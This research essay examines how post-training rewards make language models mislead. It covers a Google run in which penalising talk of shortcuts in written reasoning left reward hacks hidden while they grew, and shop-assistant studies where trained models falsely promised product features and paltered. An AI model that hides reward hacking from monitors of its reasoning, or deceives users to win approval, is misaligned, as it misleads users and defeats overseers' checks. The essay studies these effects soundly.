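A Google experiment shows how post-training can appear to remove reward hacking without reducing it. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. Models that reason in writing often mention such a shortcut before they take it. In a small training run that didn't feed into any released model, Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning as well as in its solutions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on one of its latest models, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of the experiment.

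According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty most likely caused the drop in mentions.

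If hacks rose by the same 26% as signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, and open ones would have fallen from 89 to about 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would have seen a drop of more than half while hacks rose by about a quarter.

The model presumably picked up this habit during reinforcement learning and not from the web, so the experiment doesn't directly test inherited dispositions. It also isn't a clean case of covering, because the hacking never stopped. But it shows that training against the visible signs of a behavior can remove the signs and leave the behavior. Spin seems especially prone to this. If graders mark down gushing adjectives, a model can drop them and still leave out that the foam sags, and a test that looks for salesmanship in the wording would count the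 spin as gone. The result also casts doubt on any test of replacement that relies on what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty for drifting away from the starting model's outputs can also lead to this outcome. Developers call it a KL penalty, after the same measure of mismatch that appears in the pretraining loss. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes reinforcement learning on open models, in some cases with this penalty. With the penalty, a model learned to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One possible reason is that a plan to cheat is unlike anything the starting model would normally write, so the penalty discourages the model from writing it out.

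KL penalties also give a theoretical reason to expect covering. If π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind reweights the answers that the starting model would have given, and never brings any of them to zero. Suppose the starting model shades 20% of its answers, a candid answer earns 1 point more than a shaded one, and β is 0.25. The odds on a shaded answer then fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the rate drops from 20% to about 0.5%. But where both answers earn the same reward, perhaps because the graders don't notice the omission, the rate stays at 20%. It also stays there in any format that the training never used. A real network uses the same parameters in every format, so candor learned in chats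 will probably spread to some of the others, and only a format test can show how far.

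## Strategic assertion that post-training itself produces

Training makes shading more common if whoever rates a model's answers prefers the shaded ones. This follows from the same formula that turns a small reward for candor into a large drop in shading. An assistant may therefore spin because its developers rewarded it for pleasing people, regardless of how much it learned from sales pages.

### How approval becomes a reward

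In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose one. Developers then fit a reward r to these choices, usually by assuming that answer a beats answer b with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose raters choose a confident, slightly shaded answer over a candid one 60% of the time. The reward for the shaded answer is then higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a shaded answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that shaded 20% of its answers before training would shade about 94% afterward, even though the raters only mildly preferred shaded answers.

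Raters can have this preference without wanting anyone to mislead them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the value of advice often depends on what happens later, whereas a rater usually has to judge it on the spot. In simplified form, the rater's estimate of an answer's value is

V = Σₛ b(s | answer) · U(s)

where s runs over the ways the world might be, b is how likely the rater thinks each one is after reading the answer, and U is what the resulting decision would be worth. The answer influences b, so a model can earn more reward by raising the rater's expectations.

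Suppose a shopper gains 1 by buying a mattress that lasts, loses 1 by buying one that sags, and gains nothing by walking away. If the assistant admits that the foam sags, the shopper leaves with 0. If it denies this, the shopper buys the mattress expecting to gain 1 but loses 1. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the truth if the shopper rates the assistant immediately, but a lower one if the shopper rates it a year later.

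### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to test this. The assistant could see full descriptions of three products, while the shopper saw at most their prices and had to ask about a required feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper, read conversations from two stores and chose the one with the more satisfying service. On ten sample scenarios, its choice always matched that of most human participants. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,000 of the model's comparisons.

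Most of the same team then tested the trained models in a second study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They wrote three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The description of the cheapest product listed the required feature as present in one version, listed it as absent in another and left it unspecified in the third. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

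| Feature in the description | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, Llama 3 8B promised the feature in more than two thirds of cases where its own data ruled the feature out. No experiment on web text has changed an assistant's honesty nearly as much.

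But even before training, the model described absent features as present 11.8% of the time. Some of these false claims were presumably plain mistakes, since it also described present features as absent, but it did that only 3.7% of the time. So the model seems to have favored good news before anyone rewarded it for satisfying shoppers.

Earlier post-training, rather than web text, could have produced some or all of that lean. Liang and colleagues call the starting model a "base LLM" and don't say whether it had been through instruction tuning. Its sample answers read like a chat assistant's, with openings such as "I'd be happy to help you with that". In the tests for *RLHS*, the same model refused 62% of requests for private information, which would be unusual for a model that had only been pretrained.

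### Measuring indifference to truth

The Bullshit Index measures how closely a model's claims follow what it represents as true:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement when asked about it directly, y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite, and r is the correlation between p and y across many statements. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or, like a consistent liar's, reverse them. An index near 1 means the claims have almost no relation to the beliefs. Training on shoppers' satisfaction raised the index by 0.285.

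Liang and colleagues take this as evidence of indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense. The models' answers to direct questions changed less than their claims did, so training seems to have made them less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. But the index can't easily distinguish indifference from motivated lying. A salesperson who says yes to almost every question will have an index near 1, even if they know which answers are false and hope to profit from them. Part of the increase follows from the assistants saying yes more often.

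The index is also high for some ordinary assistants. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, GPT-4o scored 0.987. This score is hard to interpret because the calculation included only scenarios with a known drawback, such as a fund that "involves high risks". If a model's beliefs hardly vary across those scenarios, they can't correlate strongly with anything.

### What kinds of misleading speech increased

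*Machine Bullshit* also counts four kinds of misleading speech, including the paltering that most honesty benchmarks can't detect. OpenAI's o3-mini judged which kinds each answer contained. The researchers estimated how each kind affected the shopper's outcome, holding the other three constant. Outcomes ranged from −1, for buying something without the required feature, to 1, for getting the feature at the lowest available price.

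| Kind | What the judge looked for | Reported increase | Effect on outcome, before training | Effect on outcome, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent praise without substance | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid commitment | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

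Paltering became more common and more harmful after training. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant correctly named two vacuums that had the filter. Afterward, it recommended a cheaper one whose filter type was unspecified, saying that it "may meet your requirement". The assistant praised the vacuum for being bagless but didn't mention that it was heavy and noisy.

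These counts are less certain than the rates of false claims. Ten people judged each of 30 conversations and barely agreed on which ones contained paltering (a Krippendorff's α of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge model matched their majority verdict 70% of the time. Readers of web pages similarly couldn't agree on which pages were selling something. The judge's instructions also list "might" and "could" as weasel words, so a model can lose marks for reporting honest uncertainty.

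Training the models to satisfy shoppers had much smaller effects outside the shopping setting. Paltering rose by about 8% on BullshitEval and 4% on political questions.

When Liang and colleagues asked various assistants to reason before answering, paltering and empty rhetoric increased. In GPT-4o mini, paltering rose by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%. Reasoning favored honesty in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, but many scenarios in BullshitEval, Liang and colleagues' benchmark, cast the model as a salesperson, which may explain the difference.

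### When the rating comes after the purchase

The best evidence that the reward caused the false claims comes from changing only when the simulated shopper gave the rating. In one version of the training for *RLHS*, the shopper chose between stores right after the conversations, while in the other the shopper first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a version of Llama 3 8B trained in one of these two ways.

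| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. Pretraining can't explain the difference between the assistants, because both started from the same model and so from the same web text.

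Collecting ratings after the purchase only helps with what the shopper has found out by then. One assistant trained this way told a shopper that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The shopper would have been satisfied with the purchase and never learned about the cheaper model. A mattress that sags after a year would cause the same problem if the rating came after a month.

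### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known habit that people attribute to training on approval ratings, but early evidence also pointed to pretraining. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user and asked a question on which the user's view was predictable. Larger models agreed with the user more often, and models without RLHF agreed about as often as those with it. Perez and colleagues suggested that web text might be responsible because it contains many conversations between like-minded people.

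A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. The two sets of models had different training data, and the prompt format may also have mattered. So learning from the web doesn't seem to make sycophancy inevitable.

The evidence that approval ratings encourage strategic assertion is stronger. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined human preference data and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues thought earlier training stages probably contributed too.

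Later experiments suggest that different rewards for pleasing people have different effects. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before the shop training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on later ones. These differences are tiny compared with the rise in false product claims, and they come without margins of error. An assistant can evidently learn to exaggerate a television's features without becoming much more likely to agree with people about other things.

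### Competing for an audience

Developers can also train a model on the approval of an audience that has no particular demands of it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, each based on a real product description, biography or news article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 different people, who chose between two messages. One training method fine-tuned the model on the winning messages, and the other also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

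A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages against their sources. The table shows the share of messages with false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
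| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The study's headline figures sound more dramatic. For example, it reports a rise in social media disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% as a 188.6% increase. The increase in Qwen's misleading sales pitches amounts to about five pitches across the 1,024 products tested. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

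Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so approval doesn't always reward falsehood. Choosing between two messages is a weak form of selection. If 1.66% of posts are false, even an audience that always preferred a false post would leave only about 3.3% false posts among the winners. Qwen's rate ended up higher, which suggests that the model learned something besides copying popular falsehoods. Perhaps the audience liked specific details, and a model that includes more details gets more of them wrong. For example, before training, Qwen or Llama described a bombing in Pakistan without giving casualty figures. One trained version put the death toll at 80, when the article reported at least 78. This would count as disinformation in the study, but it looks more like carelessness than strategy.

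The effect in the simulated shop was far larger, probably because a single false claim could decide the shopper's choice there. El and Zou also instructed their models to stay truthful, and the models had many honest ways to make their messages more appealing. In a check with real people, 56% preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the originals, although the share of pitches with misleading claims had risen by only a third of a percentage point.

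A message can also persuade people without misleading them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Texts from a model trained on conspiracy web pages shifted readers' opinions by 0.103 on the study's scale. Fine-tuning the model on persuasive arguments raised the shift to 0.178. Further training to prefer the most effective arguments made no clear difference (0.185). The researchers didn't check whether the arguments were true.

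### Rewards for guessing

Rewarding only correct answers can teach a model to guess confidently, even if the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even if the training text contains no errors, because a model can't infer arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns. Later training then fails to remove these errors, since most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know.

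Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model the threshold t. The expected score for a guess that is right with probability p is then

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

Stating a guess as fact breaks the second part of Grice's maxim of Quality, which forbids claims without adequate evidence. Whether this counts as strategic depends on how the model learned to do it. A pretrained model may guess only because web pages rarely consist of someone admitting that they don't know, whereas a model that learned to guess from how its answers were graded in post-training is choosing what to state for its effect on the score.

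The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and reports how often each model, when it doesn't answer correctly, gives a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate varies widely between models.

Models with different rates can give the same number of wrong answers overall. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, as does one that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on a sixth of the rest. The wide differences in rates between models, like those in MASK honesty scores, probably have more to do with later training than with web text. Developers may reward uncertainty differently, but the rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

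### Separating inheritance from reward

An inherited habit and a later reward can work together. In the ideal case with a KL penalty, their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale:

log odds after training = log odds before training + Δr / β

where Δr is the extra reward for a misleading answer. With the 58-fold push from the earlier example, a model that misleads 20% of the time ends at 94%, one that starts at 5% ends at 75%, and one that starts at 0.1% ends at about 5%. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model sometimes gives. Web text may therefore supply a repertoire of sales talk that a reward for satisfaction makes common, even if the model seldom used it before.

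The reward might also do this by making the model more likely to write as a salesperson, rather than by teaching it individual false claims. In that case, the model should also pick up other sales habits that raters never rewarded, such as urging customers to order today. Nobody seems to have tested for this in the shop assistants.

To measure the two contributions separately, an experimenter would have to vary both the web text and the reward. The shop experiment kept the starting model the same and changed the reward. The missing half would start from two base models, one pretrained on sales pages and the other on plain rewrites of them. After identical instruction tuning, a copy of each would train on immediate ratings and another on ratings after the outcome. If L(c, r) is the log odds of a misleading answer with corpus c and reward r, then

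effect of the corpus = L(sales pages, r) − L(plain rewrites, r)

effect of the reward = L(c, immediate) − L(c, after the outcome)

If approval ratings alone cause spin, the first difference should be about zero under both rewards. If web text also contributes, the model trained on sales pages should mislead shoppers more, perhaps even when they rate it after the outcome.

Comparing percentages could hide the web text's effect. Suppose that before rewards, the model trained on sales pages misleads 20% of the time and the other model 10%. The same 58-fold increase in odds raises these rates to 94% and 87%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, although the first model's odds of misleading are still 2.25 times the second's. With an even stronger reward, both models would mislead nearly every time, and the web text would seem not to matter.

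The shop would suit a small version of this experiment because it supplies all the facts in the prompt, so the model only has to report what is in a product description.
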